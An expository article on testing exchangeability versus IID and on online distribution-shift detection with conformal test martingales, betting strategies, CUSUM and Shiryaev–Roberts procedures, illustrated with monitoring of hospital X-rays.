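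Some failures of exchangeability are also undetectable. A sequence of coin tosses isn't exchangeable if the first toss uses a different coin from the rest. Ramdas and colleagues point out that nobody could reliably detect this, because a single toss carries so little information.

### De Finetti's theorem

Picking a distribution at random and then drawing IID observations from it always gives an exchangeable sequence, as *Formal construction of some exchangeable structures* (2023) notes. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for infinite sequences there is no other way to get one. For coin tosses, the theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence has some distribution μ over the coin's bias such that

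P(x₁, …, x_N) = ∫ p^k (1 − p)^(N − k) dμ(p)

for every N, where k is the number of heads among x₁, …, x_N. In the example above, μ gives probability 1/2 to p = 0.7 and 1/2 to p = 0.3, so the integral is just an average of two terms. De Finetti first proved the theorem for sequences of 0s and 1s, and later for real numbers. Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended it to practically every kind of data that occurs in applications, including images.

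The argument about the two coins therefore covers every infinite exchangeable sequence. Vovk (2025), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, concludes that any valid test of IID for infinite sequences is also a valid test of exchangeability, and vice versa. A hospital that monitors its X-rays with no fixed end date has a potentially infinite sequence, so testing whether all of its potential data are exchangeable is in effect testing whether they are IID.

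The theorem fails for finite sequences. Suppose an urn contains one red ball and one black ball, and somebody draws both. The orders red–black and black–red each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but their colors never match. Two IID draws with probability p of red match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2 for every p. Any mixture of such draws also matches with probability at least 1/2, so no mixture can reproduce the draws from the urn.

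*J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains that the theorem can fail because some finite exchangeable sequences cannot be extended. If a third draw were exchangeable with the first two, every pair of draws would have to differ, which is impossible with only two colours.

The failure matters less when the data are a small part of a larger exchangeable sequence. If an urn holds ten balls, five of each colour, two draws without replacement match 44% of the time. With 1,000 balls, again split evenly, they match 49.95% of the time, close to the 50% for IID draws. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman gave general bounds on this error in 1980. According to *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025), the difference between drawing with and without replacement grows roughly in proportion to the fraction of the urn drawn. A random sample of 100 patients from a pool of 10,000 is therefore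 nearly IID, but a random ordering of all 10,000 is not.

### How far apart are the two hypotheses?

Vovk measured the gap for finite binary sequences in *Testing randomness*. For any event E, such as "the sequence is ten 0s followed by ten 1s", he defines the upper IID probability as the highest probability that any IID distribution gives to E. The upper exchangeability probability is the highest that any exchangeable distribution gives to it. A test at the 5% level can raise an alarm on E only if the relevant upper probability is at most 5%. For sequences of length N, he proves that

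P_iid(E) ≤ P_exch(E) ≤ 1.5√N × P_iid(E)

The first inequality holds because every IID distribution is exchangeable. The second limits how much stronger the evidence against IID can be than the evidence against exchangeability.

For example, an exchangeable distribution gives the same probability to every order of ten 0s and ten 1s. There are 184,756 such orders, so it can give ten 0s followed by ten 1s a probability of at most 1/184,756. An IID distribution in which a 1 has probability p gives this sequence a probability of p¹⁰(1 − p)¹⁰, which is highest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/2²⁰ = 1/1,048,576. The exchangeable maximum is 5.7 times the IID maximum, which is within the bound of 1.5√20 = 6.7. Both hypotheses look untenable after such a sequence.

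The factor of √N arises because an exchangeable distribution can fix the number of 1s. In a sequence of twenty, it can make that number exactly ten every time, whereas twenty fair coin tosses give exactly ten heads only 17.6% of the time. The ratio of 5.7 is 1/0.176. In longer sequences, the spread in the number of heads grows in proportion to √N, so the probability of getting exactly half heads shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N.

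The bound also limits the false alarm rate if the hospital uses a test designed for IID to reject exchangeability. With 10,000 yes-or-no observations, 1.5√N is 150, so a test at the 0.01% level for IID has a false alarm rate of at most 1.5% under exchangeability. Vovk notes that researchers in the algorithmic theory of randomness usually ignore a factor of this size, but that it is substantial in statistics.

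A test of IID can therefore detect some violations that no test of exchangeability can. For example, the exact half-and-half split described earlier is evidence against IID regardless of the order of the data. Vovk's 2025 paper gives an upper IID probability of 2.52% for 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, which is low enough to reject IID at the 5% level if the tester chose this event in advance. A developer who selects exactly 500 pneumonia patients and 500 healthy ones, then shuffles them, creates this kind of dataset.

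With more than two possible values, the gap can be much wider. A sequence of seven different items in random order is exchangeable, but seven IID draws would include each item exactly once at most 0.6% of the time. For N items, the ratio between the two upper probabilities can reach N^N / N!, which is about 43 million for N = 20. Vovk argues that the gap makes little difference to conformal prediction, because it matters only for sequences that would be very unusual under IID.

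### What shuffling destroys

If the hospital shuffles the ten 0s and ten 1s, it destroys the evidence that the 0s came first. Only the number of 1s remains, and ten out of twenty is the most likely result for a fair coin. Shuffling also removes other order effects, and the hospital can test for them only if it has kept the dates or the original order.

However, shuffling doesn't make the data IID. A shuffled file of 1,000 images from 250 of the mammography exams described earlier still contains every exam number exactly four times. If the images were IID draws, the probability that each of 250 specified exam numbers would appear exactly four times would be at most about 10⁻¹⁷⁵. We know this file isn't IID from its design, without a test, but it shows how far from IID an exchangeable dataset can be. Shuffling also doesn't fix error bars that wrongly treat the 1,000 images as independent.

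### What several independent runs would add

Repeating the whole procedure makes the two-coin example testable. Suppose somebody picks a coin at random, tosses it 1,000 times, puts it back, and does this five times. If all 5,000 tosses were IID, the five shares of heads would typically differ by only a few percentage points. With the two coins, some runs will probably have about 70% heads and others about 30%, and a two-sample test between any such pair will detect the difference almost every time. The test can fail to find a difference if all five runs use the same coin, but the probability of that is only 1/16.

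For a medical classifier, each run might be a different hospital. Suppose the classifier is 95% accurate at half of all hospitals and 85% accurate at the others, depending on how each one set up its scanner. A developer who tests it on 10,000 patients at a single hospital might measure an accuracy of 95%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. If nothing changes at that hospital, this is a good estimate for its future patients, and the developer's inability to distinguish IID from exchangeable data doesn't matter. But accuracy at the next hospital could be ten points lower, and testing more patients at the first wouldn't reveal this. If the developer tested at 20 randomly chosen hospitals instead, the standard error of the average accuracy across all hospitals would be about 1.1 points, and adding patients at each hospital would barely reduce it, while adding hospitals would.

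## How can exchangeability be tested while the data arrive?

A hospital can test exchangeability online by tracking the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets that its X-rays are not exchangeable. The game is fair if the X-rays are exchangeable, so a large fortune is evidence that they aren't. In the best-known version, the conformal test martingale, software turns each new X-ray into a p-value and the gambler bets on the p-values.

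### From X-rays to p-values

The p-values start from the symmetric nonconformity scores described earlier, which are higher for stranger images. When the nth X-ray arrives, the software scores all n images and computes

pₙ = (#{i : αᵢ > αₙ} + θₙ × #{i : αᵢ = αₙ}) / n

Here αᵢ is the score of image i, # is the number of images from 1 to n that meet the condition, and θₙ is a fresh random number between 0 and 1. Strange images get small p-values. For example, if the 20th X-ray has the third-highest score so far, two images score higher and only the 20th itself has that score, so its p-value is (2 + θ₂₀)/20, which is between 0.10 and 0.15.

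The random number matters most when many scores tie. Suppose an image scores 1 if the pneumonia classifier flags it and 0 otherwise, and the classifier flags 3 of the first 20 images. If the 20th image is flagged, its p-value is drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.15. If not, it is drawn uniformly between 0.15 and 1. Under exchangeability, the 20th image has a 15% chance of being one of the three flagged, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and 1.

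Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a version without the random number, which in effect rounds each p-value up. The gambler then loses slightly on average under exchangeability. The limit on false alarms still holds, as long as the payout never increases as the p-value increases.

The p-values are also independent of one another, even though each one reuses all the earlier images. For example, three images of different brightness can arrive in six orders. The second image can have two ranks among the first two, and the third can have three ranks among all three. That makes six combinations of ranks, and each comes from exactly one order. If all the orders are equally probable, so are all the combinations, and knowing one rank gives no information about the other. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general case with a similar argument. Once the set of the first 20 images is known, the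 20th p-value depends only on their order, which doesn't affect the 21st p-value.

The p-values would not be independent if the hospital compared every new image with the same fixed reference sample. If that sample happened to be darker than usual, all the new images would look bright by comparison, and their p-values would all be low.

### Placing a bet

The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Before each p-value they choose a betting function f, and the p-value then multiplies their capital by f(p). The function can't be negative, and it must integrate to 1:

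∫₀¹ f(p) dp = 1

For a uniform p-value, this integral is the average of f(p), so under exchangeability the gambler neither gains nor loses on average. The gambler can change the function at every step, using the earlier p-values as a guide. After n X-rays the capital is the running product

Sₙ = f₁(p₁) × f₂(p₂) × … × fₙ(pₙ)

A process whose expected next value always equals its current value is called a martingale, which is where the method gets its name.

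A gambler who expects strange images could use f(p) = 1 − (p − 1/2). A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the capital by 1.45, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.55. If every p-value is 0.05, the capital passes 100 at the thirteenth X-ray, when it rises from 86 to 125. Real p-values rarely stay that low for long, because images taken after a change join the comparison sample and make later ones look less strange.

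### Ville's inequality and e-values

How large must the capital be before the hospital raises an alarm? Ville's inequality states that under exchangeability, for any c > 1,

P(Sₙ ≥ c for some n) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the gambler plans to stop as soon as their capital reaches c. The game is fair, so their expected capital when they stop is still at most 1. If they had more than a 1/c chance of reaching c, their expected capital would be above 1.

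A hospital that raises an alarm at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, even if it checks after every patient for decades. With the weekly batch test described earlier, the chance of at least one false alarm was 88% in the first year.

The capital is an e-value, a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. An e-value of 100 or more has a probability of at most 1% under the null hypothesis, so the reciprocal of an e-value is a valid p-value. The reciprocal of a p-value is not an e-value, because its expected value is infinite when the p-value is uniform. This is why the gambler gets only 1.45, instead of 20, for a p-value of 0.05.

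The average of several e-values is also an e-value, no matter how they depend on one another, so a hospital that can't decide between two scores can run a test with each and average the two e-values at a fixed date.

### The Simple Jumper

The bet 1 − (p − 1/2) makes money only if the p-values are mostly small. If the hospital's images become more typical over time, for example because a technician fixes a noisy scanner, the p-values tend to be large. Thirteen p-values of 0.95 would reduce the gambler's capital to 0.0004.

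The Simple Jumper bets in both directions. As Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Betting on Moments*, describes it, the capital sits in five accounts, one for each ε in {−1, −1/2, 0, 1/2, 1}, and the account for ε uses the betting function

f(p) = 1 + ε(p − 1/2)

Each account starts with 1/5. At every step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes a fraction J of the money in each account, pools it, and divides the pool equally among the five accounts.
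2. It multiplies each account by its own f(p).
3. It reports the total as the new capital.

Suppose J = 0.01 and every p-value is 0.05. The first p-value leaves the total capital at exactly 1, because gains in two accounts cancel losses in two others. But more of the money is now in the winning accounts, so the second p-value raises the capital to 1.10. The capital passes 100 at the seventeenth p-value, only four steps later than it would for a gambler who knew the right direction in advance. By symmetry, seventeen p-values of 0.95 would produce the same capital.

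The sharing in the first step, known as jumping, keeps some money in every account in case the p-values change direction. If the account with ε = −1 has grown through a run of small p-values and large ones then start to arrive, the account with ε = 1 always has at least 0.2% of the total to start from. A larger J makes switching faster but moves more money out of the winning account at every step.

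### Learning the bet from past p-values

A gambler can also lose by betting too much in the right direction. Suppose 70% of p-values fall below 1/2. If the gambler's capital is multiplied by 1.4 when that happens and by 0.6 otherwise, its logarithm grows on average by

0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6 = 0.082

per p-value, and the capital reaches 100 after about 56. With the bolder factors of 1.9 and 0.1, the logarithm falls by 0.24 per p-value and the gambler is soon almost bankrupt. Vovk shows that the fastest average growth in the logarithm comes from using the true probability density of the p-values as the betting function. In this example, that density is 1.4 on the lower half and 0.6 on the upper half.

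The gambler doesn't know the true density, but can estimate it. In *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line*, Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues (2012) smooth the past p-values into a density curve and use it as the next bet. They prove that in the long run the gambler's capital grows at least as fast with this method as with any fixed, positive and continuous betting function. The proof assumes that the p-values settle into a stable distribution and that the estimate converges to it.

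They compared it with an older method based on the bets

f(p) = κp^(κ − 1), for κ between 0 and 1

With κ = 1/2, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, much more than the Simple Jumper's limit of 1.5, but a p-value near 1 halves the capital. The older method, the simple mixture, averages the capital over all values of κ and can profit only from an excess of small p-values.

On the USPS handwritten digits, the simple mixture ended with 2.0 × 10¹⁰ and the plug-in method with 3.9 × 10⁸. The p-values were mostly too small, so the plug-in method's extra flexibility only lowered its final value. On 6,435 patches of satellite images, the p-values bunched in two places, and the plug-in method ended with 1.8 × 10¹⁷, compared with 560 for the simple mixture. Both values are large enough to reject exchangeability, but after the first 1,000 patches the plug-in method had already reached 3.7 ×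 10¹⁵, while the simple mixture was at only 0.013.

### Handwritten digits and absent workers

Vovk reports a much larger capital for the USPS digits. His gambler also uses the bets κp^(κ − 1), but can change κ along the way and sit out some rounds. After all 9,298 digits in their original order, the capital was 4.71 × 10¹⁸. When he shuffled the digits, the same gambler ended with 0.0142, because betting on uniform p-values tends to lose money.

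The online test could have been useful while the digits were arriving, whereas Bartels's test needed the whole file. Vovk judges from the path of the capital that retraining a digit classifier would definitely have been desirable after about the 2,400th digit.

His other example is a record of 740 absences at a Brazilian courier company between 2007 and 2010. He scored each absence with the nearest-neighbour ratio described earlier, using disciplinary failure as the label and the worker's age, education and number of children as the features. The gambler sorted past p-values into ten bins, each starting with ten dummy p-values, and bet on each bin in proportion to its total. If 25 of the first 100 p-values had fallen into the top bin, another p-value in that bin would have multiplied the capital by (10 + 25)/(10 + 10) = 1.75.

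The capital ended at 100.50, and at 0.00841 after shuffling. The first result is just above 100, the threshold for decisive evidence on a scale proposed by the statistician Harold Jeffreys. Vovk chose the features partly by judgement, so other choices might have failed. He reports that varying the settings gave similar and often stronger results, including one capital of 3,446.75. Picking the best of many attempts would break the guarantee, but averaging them is allowed. Even if he had also tried 28 settings that ended with zero capital, the average over all 30 would have been 118.

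However, none of his settings detected the violation before about the 650th absence, near the end of the three years. A manager hoping to investigate a change in absences would have waited a long time for the alarm.

### Better bets and better scores

The Simple Jumper's bets are linear functions of the p-value, so its capital can grow only if the average p-value moves away from 1/2. Suppose the score is brightness and a faulty scanner makes half the images much too bright and half much too dark. The p-values might alternate between 0.05 and 0.95, which average 1/2, and the bet 1 − (p − 1/2) would then multiply the capital by 1.45 × 0.55 ≈ 0.80 for each pair.

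Hallberg Szabadváry replaces the straight line with shifted Legendre polynomials, a family of curves that each integrate to 0 between 0 and 1. The one of degree two gives the bet

f(p) = 1 + ε(6p² − 6p + 1)

With ε = 1, a p-value of 0.05 or 0.95 multiplies the capital by 1.715, so the capital passes 100 at the ninth X-ray. With a negative ε, the capital grows when p-values fall near the middle instead. Polynomials of higher degree test for lopsidedness and other features of the distribution. The idea goes back to a batch test that Jerzy Neyman published in 1937, which uses the same polynomials to look for smooth departures from uniformity.

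Combining several degrees in one bet makes the number of accounts grow exponentially. Using five values of ε for each of three polynomials gives 5³ = 125 accounts. The Variational Legendre Jumper updates each polynomial's accounts separately, which reduces the number to 15, and Hallberg Szabadváry reports minimal loss of power. Another version averages over several values of J, since the hospital won't know in advance how quickly its data will change.

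A better score can sometimes achieve the same thing as a better bet. If the hospital scores its X-rays by their distance from the median brightness, images that are too bright or too dark all get small p-values, and the ordinary Simple Jumper can detect the fault. But no bet can make up for a bad score. A constant score is allowed, for example, but it makes all the images tie, so the p-values are purely random whatever happens to the scanner.

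Hallberg Szabadváry takes the score as given and cites Hore and Ramdas (2026) on how to choose it. They introduced a conformal Neyman–Pearson lemma for optimally detecting changes in distribution. It is named after the classic lemma, which applies to two known distributions. A hospital monitoring for unknown faults doesn't have two known distributions, so it still has to decide which kinds of change matter most.

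### Why seeing all the data makes the gambler powerless

The gambler sees only the p-values, not the X-rays. Ramdas and colleagues prove that the gambler could not win without some restriction of this kind.

Suppose a gambler watches a coin directly and bets on each toss. Heads multiplies their capital by a, and tails multiplies it by b. If the probability of heads is p, the bet is fair when

pa + (1 − p)b = 1

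The null hypothesis includes every IID coin, so this must hold for every p. The only solution is a = b = 1, which means not betting. Letting the game favour the house doesn't help, because then neither a nor b can be above 1 and the capital can never rise. Using earlier tosses to choose a and b doesn't help either, because the game must stay fair for every coin that could have produced them. Even after nine heads in ten tosses, that includes a coin that lands heads 10% of the time.

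Ramdas and colleagues explain the result by imagining that someone swaps the coin before each toss. A game that is fair for every coin remains fair despite the swaps. Swapping can imitate any sequence of heads and tails, including one from the sticky coin, which behaves like a 90% coin after each head and a 10% coin after each tail. The gambler therefore can't profit from the sticky coin either.

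Conformal p-values avoid the problem because the gambler sees only the p-values, not the data. Suppose brightness follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the first image has a brightness of 130. The second image will almost certainly be darker, which would put its p-value above 1/2. A gambler who saw the 130 could profit from this even though the data are IID, but the first p-value alone wouldn't help, because it is a random number that doesn't depend on the image's brightness.

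The random tie-breaking is also essential for yes-or-no data. Vovk points out that without it, an observer could usually work out the original data from the rises and falls in the capital.

### Playing against every coin at once

Ramdas and colleagues instead let the gamblers see everything. Nobody can bet successfully against all coins in one game, but it is easy to bet against a single known coin. They therefore imagine one gambler for each possible coin, all playing at once, and measure the evidence by the capital of the poorest. If the data come from some IID coin, the gambler betting against that coin is in a fair game, and the poorest gambler can't have more than that gambler does. The poorest gambler's capital is therefore an e-process, meaning that its expected value is at most 1 whenever the observer decides to stop.

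Each gambler's capital is a likelihood ratio, so the poorest gambler has

(probability of the data under the alternative) / (highest probability under any IID coin)

This construction is called universal inference. Suppose the alternative is a coin that strictly alternates, starting with tails. After seven tosses that fit this pattern, the numerator is 1. The best-fitting IID coin lands heads 3/7 of the time and gives the sequence a probability of (3/7)³ × (4/7)⁴ = 0.0084, so the capital is 119, which is above the threshold of 100.

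In practice the alternative is unknown, so Ramdas and colleagues use a weighted average over all coins whose next toss depends only on the previous one, known as first-order Markov chains. Averaging reduces the capital by a factor roughly proportional to the number of tosses, which is small compared with exponential growth. For the sticky coin, the capital eventually grows by a factor of about 1.44 per toss.

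The method also detects some violations it wasn't designed for. Ramdas and colleagues simulated 5,000 tosses of a coin with a 10% chance of heads, followed by 5,000 tosses of a coin with a 40% chance. The tosses are independent, but a head is more likely to come from the second half, where the next toss is also more likely to be a head. Over the whole sequence, about 34% of tosses after a head are heads, compared with 22% after a tail. The evidence fell slowly before the change and then grew quickly, and the corresponding p-value ended below 10⁻²⁰.

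However, the method can miss a perfectly regular pattern. If the coin repeats two tails and two heads forever, half of all heads are followed by another head, as with a fair coin, and the capital shrinks towards 0. Looking back two tosses would reveal the pattern, and Ramdas and colleagues outline how to include longer memories. The method also requires observations with only a few possible values, so it can monitor the pneumonia classifier's yes-or-no outputs but not the X-rays.

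### Betting on pairs

Saha and Ramdas found a way to bet on data of any kind. The gambler sees the next two observations, with only their order hidden, and bets on which came first. Under exchangeability both orders are equally probable, whatever the distribution, so the gambler faces a known 50–50 bet.

Suppose the sticky coin's last toss was heads, and the next two tosses include one head and one tail. Heads then tails has probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and tails then heads has probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so the first order is nine times as likely. The best bet multiplies the capital by 1.8 if heads comes first and by 0.2 if tails does. If the two tosses are the same, there is no order to bet on, and the capital doesn't change.

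The gambler has to estimate these probabilities from earlier tosses. Bad estimates reduce the power, but they can't cause extra false alarms, because the bet is fair under exchangeability whatever the estimates are. Because the observations are paired, the hospital can stop only after an even number of them. Saha and Ramdas also analyse groups of three, which often make the capital grow faster but allow stopping only after every third observation.

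They prove that the capital grows exponentially if each toss depends on the previous one, except in cases where the coin can get stuck on one side, but the rate varies greatly. Only 10% of the sticky coin's pairs contain both a head and a tail, so even a gambler who knows the coin's exact behaviour needs about 250 tosses to reach a capital of 100, compared with about 28 for a coin that switches sides 90% of the time.

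Saha and Ramdas simulated both of these coins and two milder ones. Universal inference accumulated evidence faster than pairwise betting, which outperformed the Simple Jumper on three of the four coins. They also applied pairwise betting to hourly measurements of six air pollutants in Beijing. The capital grew clearly for all six, as expected, because pollution in one hour is a good predictor of pollution in the next. Universal inference in its current form couldn't have tested these measurements because they are continuous.

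### Which violations each method can detect

| Method | Data it can handle | Designed to detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal test martingale | Any, given a score | New observations that look more or less strange than earlier ones | Lacks a general proof of power |
| Universal inference | A few possible values | Dependence on the previous observation, or the last few | Can't handle images or continuous measurements |
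| Pairwise betting | Any, given a model of the alternative | Dependence between neighbouring observations | Learns nothing from pairs of equal values |

The first weakness, which Saha and Ramdas point out, is that nobody had proved that conformal tests are certain to detect any particular class of violations. The theorem of Fedorova and colleagues compares one betting method with others, but it doesn't guarantee that the bettor's capital will grow under any of them.

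For the hospital's new scanner, however, a conformal test works much better than pairwise betting. On the day of the switch, at most one pair contains an image from each scanner. In every later pair, both images come from the new scanner and either order is equally likely, so the gambler has no advantage, however much the new images differ from the old ones. Pairwise betting does almost as badly with the ageing detector, whose brightness changes so little from one patient to the next that even the best possible bets on the order would need well over 100,000 pairs to reach 100. A conformal test compares each image with all the earlier ones, so it can detect the accumulated change.

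## When should a monitor that runs indefinitely raise an alarm?

A gambler who bets against exchangeability loses money while nothing is wrong, so a monitor that has run for years can be almost bankrupt when something finally changes. Suppose the gambler always makes the bet f(p) = 1 − (p − 1/2), which pays off when new X-rays look strange. If the X-rays are exchangeable, the expected capital stays at 1, but the logarithm of the capital changes on average by

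∫₀¹ ln(1.5 − p) dp = −0.045

per X-ray, a loss of about 4.5%. After 1,000 quiet X-rays the capital is typically around 2 × 10⁻²⁰. The expected value stays at 1 only because of a minute chance of an enormous fortune.

If the scanner then breaks and every p-value is 0.05, the gambler needs about 135 p-values to reach 100, compared with 13 if the scanner had broken at the start. If it breaks after a million normal X-rays, the gambler needs about 122,000.

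More careful betting slows the losses. Vovk and colleagues use a Simple Jumper with J = 0.01 and three accounts instead of five. One account never bets, so the total capital can't fall below about 0.0004 in 1,000 X-rays. But Vovk and colleagues point out that the capital inevitably declines when nothing changes, so raising an alarm at a fixed capital works well at first but becomes less and less efficient. In an example with a fixed bet, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) show in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that if the change comes late and there has been no false alarm, the delay is almost certain to be at least about 9% of the time before the change.

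### CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts

A monitor can avoid this by ignoring losses from before the change. If Sₙ is the capital after n X-rays, then Sₙ/Sᵢ is what a gambler making the same bets would have now after joining with a capital of 1 just after X-ray i. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) procedure, which E. S. Page published in 1954 for other kinds of data, uses the largest of these ratios. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds them up:

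γₙ = max over i < n of Sₙ/Sᵢ

Rₙ = Σ Sₙ/Sᵢ, summed over i = 0 to n − 1

Either procedure raises an alarm when its statistic reaches a threshold c. The software doesn't need to store all the old values of S, because both statistics start at 0 and follow simple recursions:

γₙ = fₙ(pₙ) × max(γₙ₋₁, 1)

Rₙ = fₙ(pₙ) × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1)

In CUSUM, a gambler with less than 1 gets a top-up to 1 before the next bet. In Shiryaev–Roberts, a new gambler joins with a capital of 1 before every X-ray, and R is the total that all of them hold. Here are four steps with the bet above:

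| p-value | Bet multiplies capital by | Capital S | CUSUM γ | Shiryaev–Roberts R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 1.44 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.78 | 1.45 | 3.54 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.14 | 2.10 | 6.58 |

However long the quiet period, 13 p-values of 0.05 are enough to bring CUSUM to 100, and 10 are enough for Shiryaev–Roberts.

The top-ups and new gamblers bring in free money, so a threshold of 100 no longer limits the chance of a false alarm to 1%. Vovk proves a different guarantee, that the expected time until a false alarm is at least c. Every bet is fair under exchangeability, so the expected total in Shiryaev–Roberts grows by exactly 1 per X-ray, the stake of the new gambler. The difference Rₙ − n is therefore a fair game, and it remains fair if the hospital stops at the alarm time τ. This gives

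E(τ) = E(R_τ) ≥ c

because the gamblers hold at least c when the alarm sounds. CUSUM can't raise an alarm any earlier, since the largest of several positive numbers is never more than their sum.

If the hospital stops the same game by X-ray m, the argument also shows that the probability of a false alarm in the first m X-rays is at most m/c. Vovk also proves that a hospital that restarts the procedure after each alarm will have, in the long run, at most one false alarm per c X-rays. This doesn't follow from the expected time between alarms alone, since he constructs a sequence of alarms in which every gap has an expected length of c, but the very long gaps become so rare that eventually there is an alarm after every observation.

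Both procedures are optimal, by certain criteria, for detecting a change from one known distribution to another. Vovk does not claim that the conformal versions are optimal, because the hospital knows neither distribution.

### Two ways to limit false alarms

The average run length is the expected time until a false alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain why a monitor can't have a finite average run length and also limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. If the average is finite, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually, because any chance of staying silent forever, such as 99%, would make the average infinite.

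If a hospital sees 100 patients a week, a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 10,000 gives an average of at least 100 weeks until a false alarm and at most a 1% chance of one in the first week. That may be acceptable if a technician only has to check the scanner after an alarm. If the hospital stops using the pneumonia classifier after an alarm, it may prefer to limit the chance of ever having a false alarm to 1%.

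The stricter guarantee makes late changes slower to detect. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that, under this guarantee, the worst-case delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the time before the change, even if the detector knows the pre-change and post-change distributions.

The logarithm comes from having to share a fixed budget. A new gambler can still join before every X-ray, but all of them together may have only 1 to start with. Stakes of 1/k for the kth gambler would add up to infinity, so the stakes have to shrink slightly faster than that. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use

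w_k = 1/ln(e + k − 1) − 1/ln(e + k)

which add up to exactly 1. A gambler who joins late has to make up for a small stake, but not for years of losses. The table shows how many p-values of 0.05 in a row would trigger an alarm with the bet above:

| Quiet X-rays before the change | One gambler, alarm at 100 | New gamblers with shrinking stakes, alarm at 100 | CUSUM, alarm at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
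| None | 13 | At most 17 | 25 |
| 1,000 | About 135 | At most 42 | At most 25 |
| 1,000,000 | About 122,000 | At most 64 | At most 25 |

The first two methods have at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, while CUSUM has an average run length of at least 10,000.

The choice of procedure may hardly matter when the shift follows a short quiet period. Vovk and colleagues compared alarms at a capital of 100, a CUSUM of 10,000 and a Shiryaev–Roberts total of 1,000,000 on wine data in which 1,000 white wines came before the red ones. They used the Simple Jumper and scored each wine by a neural network's error in predicting its quality. The median delays were 55, 55 and 51 red wines. Changing the score mattered much more. With Shiryaev–Roberts, the median delay was 27 red wines for a score that measures the distance to the nearest training wine, and 562 for the absolute errors of a support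 vector machine.

### Test-time contamination

The calculations above assume that the p-values stay at 0.05 after the change. But a conformal test compares each new X-ray with all the earlier ones, which soon include X-rays from after the change, so the p-values rise and the evidence weakens. This is called test-time contamination.

Suppose the hospital has 100 old images, and a new scanner makes every image brighter than any of them. If the score is brightness, the first new image ranks first of 101 and gets a p-value below 0.01. The mth new image is equally likely to have any rank among the first m new images, so its p-value is uniform between 0 and m/(100 + m). The upper limit is 0.5 for the 100th new image and 0.9 for the 900th. After about 1,300 new images, the bet 1 − (p − 1/2) starts losing money again, even though the two scanners differ as much as before.

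A change this extreme would trigger an alarm long before then, but a subtler one might not. In one run on the wine data, Vovk and colleagues saw the capital stop growing after roughly 900 red wines, by which point red wines had become the "new normal". CUSUM can't prevent this, because it restores the gambler's money but doesn't affect the p-values.

Contamination is worst when the change comes early, before the hospital has collected many old images. If it has 10,000 old images, 100 new ones make up only about 1% of the comparison sample. Lost capital is a bigger problem when the change comes late, because the loss grows the longer the data stay unchanged.

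### Using a fixed reference sample

Comparing every new image with the same 100 old ones keeps images from after the change out of the comparison sample. But the p-values are then no longer independent, because they are all affected by the peculiarities of that sample.

With 100 reference images, the average p-value typically differs from 1/2 by about 0.03 by chance. A gambler who bets optimally on this bias reaches a capital of 100 after about 900 patients. A monitor that ignores the bias will therefore almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

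The conditional conformal martingale, which Shaer and colleagues introduced, charges the gambler a tax to cover this error. As Liu and colleagues describe it, each p-value multiplies the capital by

1 + κ(η(p − 1/2) − |η|ε)

where η, between −1 and 1, is the direction and size of the bet. The tax rate ε is a limit on how far the reference sample's cumulative distribution function may be from the true one, and κ is a constant that keeps the capital from going negative. A standard choice for n reference images is

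ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

and the true error is within this limit with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 5%, the tax rate is 0.14 with 100 reference images and 0.043 with 1,000. The gambler can make money in the long run only if the average p-value differs from 1/2 by more than this.

If the error is within the limit, the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most the chosen level α. The reference sample could also be misleading, with probability at most δ, which raises the overall bound to α + (1 − α)δ. If α and δ are both 5%, the bound is 9.75%.

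Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the tax by calculating the dependence exactly. The n reference images divide the brightness scale into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that the tth new image falls into gap j, given where the earlier ones fell, is

(1 + number of earlier new images in gap j) / (n + t)

With three reference images there are four gaps, and the first new image falls into each with probability 1/4. If it falls into the top gap, the probability that the next one does too rises to 2/5, because the first result suggests that the gap covers a large share of patients. The gambler can bet at the correct odds without knowing the distribution of brightness, because the formula doesn't depend on it. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most α, with no allowance for unlucky reference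 samples. This probability is averaged over all possible reference samples, so a hospital with an unusual one may face a higher risk.

Kuang and Xia tried a bet on the average rank, similar to the one in the conditional method. In nine simulations with 1,000 reference values and a shift in the mean, it reached an 80% detection rate with 10% to 23% fewer observations than the conditional method. The gap was much larger with tiny reference samples. They monitored how uncertain an image classifier was about photographs from CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions such as blur, and counted the observations required to detect 80% of the most severe corruptions:

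| Reference images | Predictive rank martingale | Conditional conformal martingale | Standard conformal test martingale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28 | Not within 5,000 | 176 |
| 30 | 23 | 3,757 | 61 |
| 50 | 20 | 94 | 40 |

The tax explains much of this. It is 0.30 with 20 reference images and δ = 5%, while an average p-value can differ from 1/2 by at most 0.5.

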